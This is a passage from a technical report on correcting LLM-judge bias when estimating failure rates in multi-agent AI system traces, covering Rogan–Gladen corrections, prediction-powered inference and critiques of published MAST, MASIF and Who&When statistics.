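Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Only the first term shrinks when the judge labels more traces. The other two depend on how many traces people have labelled.

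Edwards and colleagues show how much this matters with a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. On a rapid test, 12 of 225 women (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to almost 10%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on only 32 uninfected women. When a condition is rare, most people tested don't have it, so a small error in the specificity changes the result more than a large error in the sensitivity.

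The MAST judge has the same problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods*, a study of prevalence estimation under misclassification, notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. If the MAST validation set contained only 13 true cases and 71 non-cases, as its scores suggest, an observed rate of 25% in 1,642 traces would be compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 44%, and an observed rate of 5% with a true rate of 0% to 8%. With 46 true cases, the most the released data allows, the first interval would narrow to about 25% to 37%.

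### Comparing two systems

Developers often use failure rates to choose between two systems or two versions of one system. Even if the judge has the same error rates on both, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so the judge's bias does not cancel out. With the MAST judge, true rates of 30% and 10% appear as 25.2% and 10.4%, a gap of about 15 points instead of 20.

The judge's errors distort results more when its error rates differ between systems. Suppose that agents in each of two systems withhold information in 20% of runs. The judge's specificity is 0.97 on both systems, but its sensitivity is 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

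| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| True cases flagged | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| Non-cases flagged | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Observed rate | 20.4% | 14.4% |

The second system appears to fail about 30% less often. With 1,000 traces from each system, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 9 percentage points, so the difference would be statistically significant under a standard test.

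Such a gap in sensitivity is plausible for agent traces, because judges find errors less reliably in longer logs. In Xu and Gao's test, judges also did far worse when the logs left out the agent's written reasoning. If a team switches to a model with hidden reasoning, or its new version takes twice as many steps, its measured failure rate may fall because the judge misses more failures. A redesign that shortens the logs may raise the measured rate because the judge finds more failures.

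*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an example from a different setting. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then received follow-up messages that pressured them in different ways. An automatic scorer marked the replies that made unsupported claims. Its pooled F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These two rates are based on only 38 and 21 replies without unsupported claims, and a formal test did not rule out that the rates were equal.

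Crayton gives firmer evidence from a larger comparison, which tested 300 model-question pairs with two follow-up prompts, one neutral and one expressing certainty that the model knew the answer. The second prompt raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the scorer is not necessarily the annotator that was wrong.

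#### Correcting both systems with the same error rates

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each system with its own error rates removes the false gap in the example above. The corrected rates are (0.204 − 0.03) / 0.87 and (0.144 − 0.03) / 0.57, which are both 20%. But this requires labelled traces from both systems. If a team saves labour by using the average sensitivity of 0.75 for both, the corrected rates are 24.2% and 15.8%. The false gap grows from 6 points to more than 8, because the formula divides it by J, which is now 0.72 for both systems.

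Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed this with real judges. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. A judge model, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows each method's estimate of the accuracy difference between Gemma and Qwen, based on that judge's labels. The last method, described below, combines judge and human labels for each model.

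| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the result much worse, and most readers would have concluded from its narrow interval that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method estimated the correct sign for the difference, but its interval did not contain the true value.

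Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system, with an interval for the difference, before trusting a shared correction. This check can flag a problem with the shared correction but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points between two models that were almost equally accurate.

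Even this check takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting that sensitivity is 0.9 on one system and 0.6 on the other, a team needs about 30 confirmed cases from each. At a prevalence of 20%, people must label about 150 random traces per system to find that many. Detecting a difference between 0.8 and 0.7 takes about 290 cases, and so about 1,450 traces, per system. Crayton gives a similar figure, 292 per condition, for detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates.

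### Failure shares across several agents

Two numbers, sensitivity and specificity, describe the judge's errors on a MAST category. A judge that names the responsible agent can make different errors for each agent, and a confusion matrix records them. Each column in this invented example shows how the judge labels the failures for which one agent was actually responsible.

| | Truly planner | Truly searcher | Truly coder |
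|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says planner | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Judge says searcher | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Judge says coder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose the planner causes 30% of failures, the searcher 50% and the coder 20%. If the judge blames the planner for 50% of the planner's failures, 10% of the searcher's and 5% of the coder's, it names the planner in 0.50 × 30% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 21% of all failures. The same calculation gives 47% for the searcher and 32% for the coder. The judge is right in 66% of cases, about as often as the best recent models on the short Who&When logs. It correctly ranks the searcher first but reverses the order of the other two, so a developer who relied on these labels would work on the coder's prompt before the planner's.

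Whether a ranking survives depends on where the errors go. If the judge is right with probability a for every agent, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other agents with probability e for each, the observed share of an agent with true share t is

observed share = e + (a − e) × t

The shares move closer together, but their order stays the same as long as a is larger than e. With an accuracy of 66% and three agents, true shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would appear as about 42%, 32% and 27%. In the matrix above, the mistakes aren't spread evenly. The planner loses 15 points of blame to the other agents and gains only 6 from them, while the coder loses 4 and gains 16. This shifts the gap between them by 21 points, which puts the coder ahead because the planner's true lead is only 10.

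An agent that is at fault far more often than the others still ranks first even when a judge makes many labelling errors. This helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues' judging methods agreed with the experts on the agent most often at fault in the Magentic-One logs. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank the other agents.

The correction for several labels works like the one for two. Lee and colleagues write the observed shares as the confusion matrix multiplied by the true shares, then recover the true shares by multiplying the observed ones by the inverse of the matrix. For observed shares of 21%, 47% and 32%, this gives true shares of 30%, 50% and 20%. If the judge labels two agents' failures in the same proportions, the matrix has two identical columns and no inverse, so the labels can't separate those agents' failures.

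In a simulation with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human-labelled examples, the correction removed most of the bias. A judge that favoured the middle of a rating scale put about 312 items in a category that truly had 250, and the corrected estimate was about 265. But the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between simulated runs as the raw counts. The matrix has six error rates to estimate for three agents and 20 for five, and each agent's column can be estimated only from that agent's failures. An agent responsible for 5% of failures would supply about ten of 200 validation examples. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

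A matrix is also reusable only when the set of agents stays fixed. In the short Who&When logs, an algorithm chose a new team of agents for each question, so anyone who wanted rates from those logs would first have to group the agents into roles.

### Combining judge labels with a random human sample

The Rogan–Gladen method uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), instead uses them to measure the bias in the rate itself. The judge labels all the traces, and people label a random sample of them, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The estimate is then

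θ̂ = (judge's rate on the other traces) − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

The term in the second brackets, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how far the judge's rate is too high or too low. The method makes no assumption about how the judge errs, only that the labelled and unlabelled traces come from the same population. The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

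Here n is the number of traces that people labelled, and N is the number with only a judge label. σ²(f) is the variance of the judge's labels, coded as 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". σ²(f − Y) is the variance of the difference between the judge's labels and the human labels, which is small if the two usually agree.

For example, suppose a team has 2,200 traces and people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

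| | Humans: present | Humans: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 44 | 4 | 48 |
| Judge: absent | 14 | 138 | 152 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

On the other 2,000 traces, the judge flags 500, or 25%. In the sample, the judge flags 24% and the humans flag 29%, so the judge's rate is 5 points too low. Adding those 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 30%. The judge and the humans differ on 18 of the 200 sampled traces, which gives σ²(f − Y) = 0.0875. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0875/200 + 0.1875/2,000), or 4.5 points.

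The table compares the ways in which the team could use the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25.0% | 23.1% to 26.9% |
| Humans alone | 29.0% | 22.7% to 35.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30.4% | 24.5% to 36.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30.0% | 25.5% to 34.5% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 29.7% | 25.5% to 34.0% |

The judge's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval does not account for the judge's bias. Without a judge, people would have to label about 390 traces instead of 200 to match the precision of prediction-powered inference.

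Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Much of the difference arises because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only for the two error rates. It leaves out the 29% failure rate that the humans found in a random sample, which is itself a valid estimate of the true rate.

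The tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

θ̂ = (human rate on the sample) + λ × (judge's rate on the other traces − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the human rate alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. A poor judge should get a λ near zero, so that the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

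#### How many traces people need to label

The next table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a given margin of error, calculated from the variance formulas of Chen, Lu and colleagues. The calculation assumes that people label a random sample, that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97, and that the judge labels enough traces to make its own sampling error negligible.

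| True rate | Margin of error | Humans alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±5 points | 323 | 206 | 135 | 126 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 384 | 342 | 213 | 181 |
| 1% | ±1 point | 380 | 2,145 | 1,200 | 323 |

For a common failure, the judge reduces the human work by more than half, from 323 labels to 126. At the MAST experts' rate of 48 minutes a trace, that is about 100 hours instead of 260. The same sample can be used for all 14 categories if the annotators check each trace for all of them.

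When a failure is rare, the judge hardly helps, and two of the methods do much worse than ignoring it. At a true rate of 1%, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and the correction adds their noise to the estimate. Tuning prevents this but reduces the number of labels needed by only about 15%. None of these figures is reliable at a rate this low, because 323 traces would contain only about three failures and the formulas assume more.

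Tuning λ can itself add error, because a team usually has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2025) shows that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the humans' exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labelled examples. For the judge in the table, the correlation is about 0.78 at a true failure rate of 30%, but only 0.39 at 1%.

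The Rogan–Gladen method also needs a sufficiently accurate judge to give a more precise rate than the same number of human labels used directly. Lee and colleagues calculate the threshold, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and at that level the method is more precise only for rates near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the threshold, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A team can run such calculations for its own case before labelling anything, using the R package that comes with *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

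#### Choosing which traces people label

If a failure is rare, annotators reading a random sample spend most of their time on traces without it. Reading mainly the traces the judge flagged would be more efficient, but that sample doesn't represent the population. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample with many difficult cases and 0.916 on a balanced one.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, solve this with a method called design-based supervised learning. The team decides in advance the probability π with which each trace goes to the annotators. It can choose any probability above zero and vary it between traces, as long as it knows the value. Each trace then gets a corrected label:

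Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, R is 1 if a person labelled the trace and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human label. The estimated rate is the average of Ỹ over all traces. In the simplest version, g is the judge's label. Egami and colleagues instead train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other features, such as the length of a text, and apply it only to items it was not trained on. If g is the judge's label and π is the same for every trace, the method is essentially prediction-powered inference.

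Suppose the judge flags 80 of 2,000 traces. The annotators read all 80 (π = 1) and one in ten of the remaining 1,920 (π = 0.1), which makes 272 labels. They confirm failures in 16 of the flagged traces and find one failure among the 192 unflagged traces they read. Each confirmed failure counts once, and the missed one counts ten times because it stands for ten unflagged traces. The estimated failure rate is therefore (16 + 10) / 2,000, or 1.3%.

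That single trace accounts for more than a third of the estimate, which would be 0.8% without it. Even so, at a true rate of 1% this design has a margin of about ±0.8 points, compared with ±1.2 points for 272 random traces that people labelled without a judge. The margin is narrower because someone checks every flag, which removes the false alarms.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 text-classification tasks, each with 100 expert labels and a language model as the judge. On detecting misinformation, the model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but its raw estimate of the rate was off by 9 points, and the 95% interval contained the true rate in only 0.6% of trials. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true rate in 96% of trials. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On detecting toxic language, the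 model was right only 57% of the time, and the corrected estimate's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so the model's labels barely improved the estimate.

### When a corrected rate is still wrong

The corrections tolerate different changes between the labelled and unlabelled traces. Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's bias as measured on the labelled traces, but that bias changes with the true failure rate. Suppose a team measures the bias on an old version of its system, where the true rate is 30% and the MAST judge's estimate is about 4.8 points too low. A new version fails in only 10% of runs, and the judge reports 10.4%. Adding the old correction gives 15.2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 10%, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for that reason,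 although it is less precise.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change when the judge doesn't. Suppose that, among traces without incorrect verification, a judge wrongly reports it in 20% of those with missing verification and 1% of the rest. If verification is missing in 10% of these traces, the false-alarm rate is 2.9%. If a new version of the system skips verification in 40% of them, the rate rises to 8.6%, and correcting with the old specificity would overestimate how often incorrect verification occurs. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of cases, such as short and long responses, and adding up the corrected results. When the system changes, the safest approach is to have people label a new random sample from it, which also makes prediction-powered inference valid again.

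Every correction method works poorly when the sample is too small. Crayton used error rates from 48 responses per prompt to try to correct the comparison between a pressure prompt and the neutral one. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Using the reference labels directly had given a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

All of these methods also treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, and Egami and colleagues warn that their method depends on accurate expert labels. This assumption matters for agent traces because experts who label them separately often disagree. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, annotators with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 would report it in about 2.9%. A correction based on their labels would also give about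 2.9%, with an interval that reflects only sampling error. The corrected rate therefore estimates what these annotators, using their own procedure, would have reported if they had read every trace.

Epidemiologists also have methods for estimating prevalence when no gold-standard test exists, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces them. One common approach uses several imperfect tests and infers each test's error rates from how often the tests agree, usually assuming that their errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for language-model judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which meant that together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system was significantly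 better than another only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

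## Published failure statistics that rest on judge labels

The best-known failure percentages for multi-agent systems come from MAST-Data. They are based on raw label counts, uncorrected for the judge's errors. Other teams have since published similar counts for their own systems.

### What the MAST percentages count

Cemri and colleagues list 210 of the 1,642 traces as human-annotated, so about 1,430 have labels only from the judge. The public file of expert labels covers 19 traces, so outsiders can use only those to estimate how often the judge wrongly reports, for example, step repetition.

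The published figures include 15.7% for step repetition and 0.85% for information withholding. The 14 figures add up to 100%, so each is a category's share of all labels, not the share of traces it affects. Multiplying a figure by the average number of labels per trace gives the share of traces affected. At 2.2 labels per trace, the experts' average in the judge's validation, step repetition would affect about 35% of traces and information withholding about 2%.

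That average varies between systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a web page that republishes the judge's labels for 1,242 of the traces, reports the share of the 14 questions that the judge answered "present" for each system. These shares imply about 2.9 labels per trace for the AG2 framework running on Claude and 1.2 for HyperAgent, a system that fixes software bugs. At those averages, a 15.7% share of labels would correspond to 45% or 19% of traces, respectively. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus all have the same rate, 8.81%, which is hard to explain except as a processing error. The page is also laid out as a benchmark leaderboard, and its legend defines 1 as "correct", so the system with the most failure labels ranks first.

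A category's share of failure labels can also rise when nothing about that category has changed. Suppose 100 runs have 200 failure labels, and 40 of them (20%) are for step repetition. If a new prompt removes 80 of the other labels, step repetition's share rises to 33%, although agents still repeat steps in 40 runs.

### How the distribution changed between versions

Cemri and colleagues published different distributions in the second (April 2025) and third (October 2025) versions of their paper. All 14 percentages in the second version match whole numbers of labels out of 601. The table shows these counts beside the published percentages.

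| Category | Version 2: labels | Version 2: share (%) | Version 3: share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 66 | 10.98 | 11.8 |
| Disobeying the role specification | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Repeating steps | 103 | 17.14 | 15.7 |
| Losing the conversation history | 20 | 3.33 | 2.8 |
| Not knowing when to stop | 59 | 9.82 | 12.4 |
| Specification, total | 251 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| Resetting the conversation | 14 | 2.33 | 2.2 |
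| Failing to ask for clarification | 70 | 11.65 | 6.8 |
| Drifting off the task | 43 | 7.15 | 7.4 |
| Withholding information | 10 | 1.66 | 0.85 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 84 | 13.98 | 13.2 |
| Misalignment between agents, total | 222 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Ending too early | 47 | 7.82 | 6.2 |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 41 | 6.82 | 8.2 |
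| Incorrect verification | 40 | 6.66 | 9.1 |
| Task verification, total | 128 | 21.3 | 23.5 |

Step repetition and acting against one's own reasoning rank first and second in both versions. Failing to ask for clarification drops from third place to eighth. That category had 70 of the 601 labels in the earlier version, and chance alone would put its share between about 9% and 14%, so the fall to 6.8% probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of traces. The elevenfold rise in ignoring another agent's input is much weaker evidence of a difference, because the earlier figure comes from a single label.

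The mix of runs changed a great deal between the versions. The second version describes an analysis of more than 200 tasks, while the third has 1,642 traces, with many more from some systems than from others. *MASIF*, which reused 1,048 of these traces, lists 597 of them as AG2 runs on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. AG2 therefore supplies at least 36% of MAST-Data, so a pooled percentage reflects its failures more than those of any other framework. A team building a customer-service system has little reason to expect the same distribution.

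The low end of the list is unreliable for another reason. At 2.2 labels per trace, the four rarest categories in the third version would each appear in between 2% and 5% of traces. The judge's pooled false-alarm rate in validation was about 3%, so false alarms alone could account for most of these labels. The data are good enough to separate common categories from rare ones, but not to rank the rare ones.

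*Repair or Resample?* used these frequencies to choose its four categories, keeping the most prevalent patterns in the MAST analysis. A failure that the MAST judge tends to miss was therefore less likely to be included, however carefully the paper's own annotators later worked.

### Comparisons between models and frameworks

Cemri and colleagues also use the labels to compare models, and in one comparison GPT-4o had 39% fewer specification failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That figure covers one of the three groups of failure categories and counts labels, and a single run can add up to five, so it doesn't mean that systems running on GPT-4o failed 39% less often. In the Stanford AIMS Lab rates, which cover all 14 categories, GPT-4o had 11% fewer labels per trace than Claude in MetaGPT, a framework whose agents write software together, and 4% fewer in AG2.

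The sample size limits the precision of the 39% figure. If each model had 100 runs, with 107 specification labels for Claude and 65 for GPT-4o, and every label were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 55% fewer labels for GPT-4o. The true interval is wider because failures in the same run tend to occur together. Still, a gap of this size is unlikely to be sampling error alone.

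The judge's errors are a more serious problem. If it caught 85% of the specification failures in Claude's traces and 52% of those in GPT-4o's, two models that failed equally often would show the same 39% gap. A difference that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap. It could arise if one model writes longer messages or explains its reasoning more fully. The judge (o1) and GPT-4o also come from the same company, and a judge may be more lenient towards a style that resembles its own. Ruling out a difference in sensitivity would take expert labels for a few dozen failures from each model, but the published validation pooled all its traces.

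The comparison between MetaGPT and ChatDev, another framework for writing software, has the same weakness. With GPT-4o in both, MetaGPT had fewer specification and misalignment failures than ChatDev but more verification failures. Their logs also differ, because ChatDev's agents mostly talk to each other in long dialogues, while MetaGPT's agents pass finished documents along. A dialogue has more places where a judge can mark that an agent failed to ask a question.

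*MASIF* reports figures for the same two frameworks on multiple-choice questions. Its judge found 33 implicit failures, meaning local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, in 21 MetaGPT traces but only one in 42 ChatDev traces, so by this count MetaGPT looks much worse. Cemri and colleagues used different tasks and definitions, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but someone could use judge-made failure counts to justify choosing either framework. The human audit included five traces from each configuration, too few to tell whether the judge missed errors in ChatDev's logs.

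### Failures in successful and failed runs

Cemri and colleagues compare how often each failure category occurs in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. They conclude that some categories, including information withholding, occur almost only in failed runs, which would give developers a good reason to fix those first.

The percentages in the table fit 10 successful and 20 failed runs of ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs of MetaGPT. On those counts, information withholding comes from one failed run in each framework. If the category were unrelated to the outcome, a single case would land in a failed run two times in three for ChatDev and three times in five for MetaGPT, and both cases would land in failed runs about 40% of the time.

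The same calculation shows how many cases a category would need. If k of the 30 ChatDev runs show it, the probability that all k are among the 20 failures by chance is

C(20, k) / C(30, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. This drops below 5% only at seven cases. For MetaGPT, it takes six. And with 14 categories under test in each framework, one or two could pass that threshold by luck. The absence of a category from successful runs is also weak evidence here, since a failure that truly occurred in a quarter of successful runs would be missing from ten of them about 6% of the time.

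*MASIF* compared outcomes on a much larger sample and found implicit failures in 140 of 258 successful traces (54.3%) and 1,181 of 1,570 failed ones (75.2%). Sampling error is small, with 95% intervals of about 48% to 60% and 73% to 77%. But the mix of systems differs between the two groups. All 223 HyperAgent traces failed, and the judge found 785 implicit failures in them, or 3.5 per trace. Across the whole collection, failed traces average 1.80 implicit failures and successful ones 0.87. Without HyperAgent, the average for failed traces falls to 1.51. A comparison within each system would be more useful than the pooled figures.

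Either way, the judge found errors in more than half of the successful runs. A developer who looks only at failed runs will see many errors that usually don't make a run fail.

### The most-blamed agent in Who&When

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct claim that judges work better for totals over many failures than for single logs. They counted how many of the 58 Magentic-One failures the experts attributed to each agent, then did the same for each of three procedures with GPT-4o as the judge. All three procedures ranked the web-browsing agent first, as the experts did, and two of them also had the same top two agents as the experts. The team concludes that such totals are a more practical basis for improving a system than labels for single logs.

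The two levels differ in difficulty. At the log level, the judge has to name one agent out of several for each of 58 logs. The statistical test has one question with four possible answers, because the experts' and judges' counts cover four agents: the assistant, the file reader, the orchestrator and the browsing agent. The three procedures also aren't independent attempts, since they use the same model on the same logs.

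One agent's dominance among the failures probably explains much of the result. A program that attributed every failure to the browsing agent would also rank it first, matching the experts without reading a log. It would still do so after the developer had fixed the browsing agent.

Dominance isn't a complete explanation, though, because a weak judge can get even a clear ranking wrong on 58 logs. The step-by-step procedure, for example, named the right agent in 34.5% of the logs when it had the correct answer to the task. Suppose, using invented shares, that the browsing agent was truly responsible for 55% of the failures, the orchestrator for 25% and the other two agents for 12% and 8%. If the judge spread its mistakes evenly over the other three agents, it would blame the browsing agent in about 17 logs and the orchestrator in about 14, on average. With a gap that small, the browsing agent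 would rank first a little less than half the time.

All three procedures ranked the browsing agent first, which suggests that their mistakes weren't spread evenly. When the judge was wrong, it probably tended to blame this agent, which often runs into visible trouble such as failed clicks and missing pages. That tendency happens to match the experts' judgment on Magentic-One, but it could put the wrong agent first on a system whose failures mostly start with less visible planning errors.

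Naagarajan and Streif describe a similar problem with positions in a log. In some of their own test data, failures by omission are labeled at the point where the agent gives up, which is always near the end, so a rule that always names the last step wins partly because of how the labels were made. They add that such data do not by themselves show that judges lack skill. The same applies to the agents in Who&When, where a useful judge and a useless but lucky one would produce the same ranking.

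A better test would use a second system with a different dominant agent, or the same system before and after a repair. As recently as February 2026, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* described Who&When as, to its authors' knowledge, the only public benchmark for this task. TraceElephant, which also covers Magentic-One but has new failures and complete traces, would now allow at least a partial repeat.

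### Studies that give each run one main failure

MAST lets a judge attach several categories to a trace. Many researchers want a single main cause for each failure because it makes a simpler chart, but which cause they choose can determine the result.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, classified the failures of twelve single models on mathematical word problems in eleven languages. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each failure category separately. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one with any evidence. Under this procedure, the most common failure in every model was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a condition in the problem and then drops or misuses it.

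Of the 1,546 failures, 775 had evidence for more than one category. Beesetty kept the judge's findings the same and changed the order in which the program tested for the categories. When the program tested first for "reasoning drift", meaning a correct start followed by an error that spreads, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six orders that can give different results, the share of collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and collapse ranked first in three.

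The dam trace would have the same problem because it fits three MAST categories. A program that tested them in MAST's order would record a failure to ask for clarification, and one that tested them in reverse order would record missing verification. Neither would record that the searcher withheld the unit.

Beesetty's remedy is to report the share of failures with any evidence for a category. This share doesn't depend on the order, but it is still affected by the judge's own errors. Native speakers read 179 of the solutions and agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a failure was a collapse (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, so the disagreement with the judge was not simply due to inconsistent human labels.

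The judge's low agreement with the second group was mostly due to the prompt. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions that the human annotators had received, with a narrower definition and an example. Failure rates based on the original prompt would have largely reflected its wording.

Some of the remaining gap came from the test questions. The judge reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, but only 1.17 times as often when one set of two problems was excluded. Translators had dropped an essential clause from the Bengali and Chinese versions of those problems, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. The judge labeled the mismatch a reasoning failure. In a table of failure rates by language, it would look as if the models were weaker in Bengali and Chinese.

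In their study of cheap models that consult a stronger advisor, Sowietzki and colleagues chart each failed run's primary category and show its other categories separately. If the 87.5% agreement from their hand check held across all 1,600-plus runs, about 200 primary labels would be wrong, more than the number of runs in a category with a 10% share.

On the programming benchmark, they found that verification failures were common regardless of how the systems consulted, and that outside rules for when to consult added many failures between agents, especially ignored advice. Part of that difference comes from the comparison itself, because a model that works alone has no advisor to ignore. The primary shares must add up to 100%, so adding this category also lowers the shares of the others.

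People also find it hard to choose a main failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, three independent annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 on the primary failure category, compared with 0.81 on the type of event at which the failure occurred.

### How later studies checked their labels

Most teams that publish failure distributions from automatic labels now check at least a sample of the labels, but the checks differ a good deal in what they can detect.

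| Study | What assigned the labels | Check on the study's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | o1 | Expert labels on about 20 traces at most |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 runs labelled by hand |
| *MASIF* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people audited 45 traces; three other models labelled 90 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | An agent that can open files and run code | Comparison with human labels |
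| *Beyond Fault Localization* | Annotators with help from algorithms or a language model | Two people accepted or rejected 180 labels |
| *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* | Fixed rules | Three language models labelled 150 runs |

The *MASIF* checks show how much a failure count depends on the standard. Two auditors reviewed 73 of the judge's findings and both kept 64 of them. They also found 21 more, five of which both had noticed. Counting only what both people accepted gives 69 failures in the sample, compared with the judge's 73, and counting everything that anyone reported gives 94. In the other check, at least three of the four models confirmed 174 failures, while Gemini alone had reported about 227. By that standard, the judge's count is about 30% too high. The paper does not adjust its published rates up or down, and its 95% intervals cover the effect of repairing a failure, not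 how common failures are.

The top of the *MASIF* ranking of error types is also uncertain. Failed tool use (24.5%) leads wrong actions (23.0%) by about 46 of 3,044 labels. The auditors agreed on the type in only 84.4% of the failures they both kept, so either type could be the most common.

Reviewing existing labels is the kind of check that takes the least work. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies agents that look for the causes of faults in large online services. Two reviewers accepted or rejected each label in a sample and agreed on 97.2% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.53. After a senior author settled the disagreements, 95.6% of the labels were accepted. The kappa is moderate because the reviewers accepted almost every label, so a few disagreements lower it sharply. A review like this can catch a wrong label, but reviewers tend to accept plausible labels, and they aren't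 looking for failures that nobody labelled.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* uses a more demanding procedure. Three experts labelled sampled runs independently and revised the categories over five rounds, until they reached a kappa of 0.85. This figure, like the 0.88 in the MAST paper, measures agreement after discussion. The team then used its judge on all 800 runs and measured the judge's agreement with human labels on the study's own data.

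Checking labels against language models can reveal mistakes, but agreement doesn't confirm that the labels are right. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how the format of tool descriptions affects agents, uses fixed rules to sort failed runs into seven types. Three language models labelled 150 of the runs without seeing the types the rules had assigned. The rules matched the models' majority label on 77% of the runs that could be compared. The rules put another 45 runs into two types that none of the models ever chose, because the models weren't shown the evidence for them. The team calls this an audit against proxies and not human validation, and uses the labels only to compare overall distributions.

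That restriction is sensible, but the distributions are still accurate only if the errors cancel. Comparisons between tool formats are accurate only if the rules make similar errors on each format.

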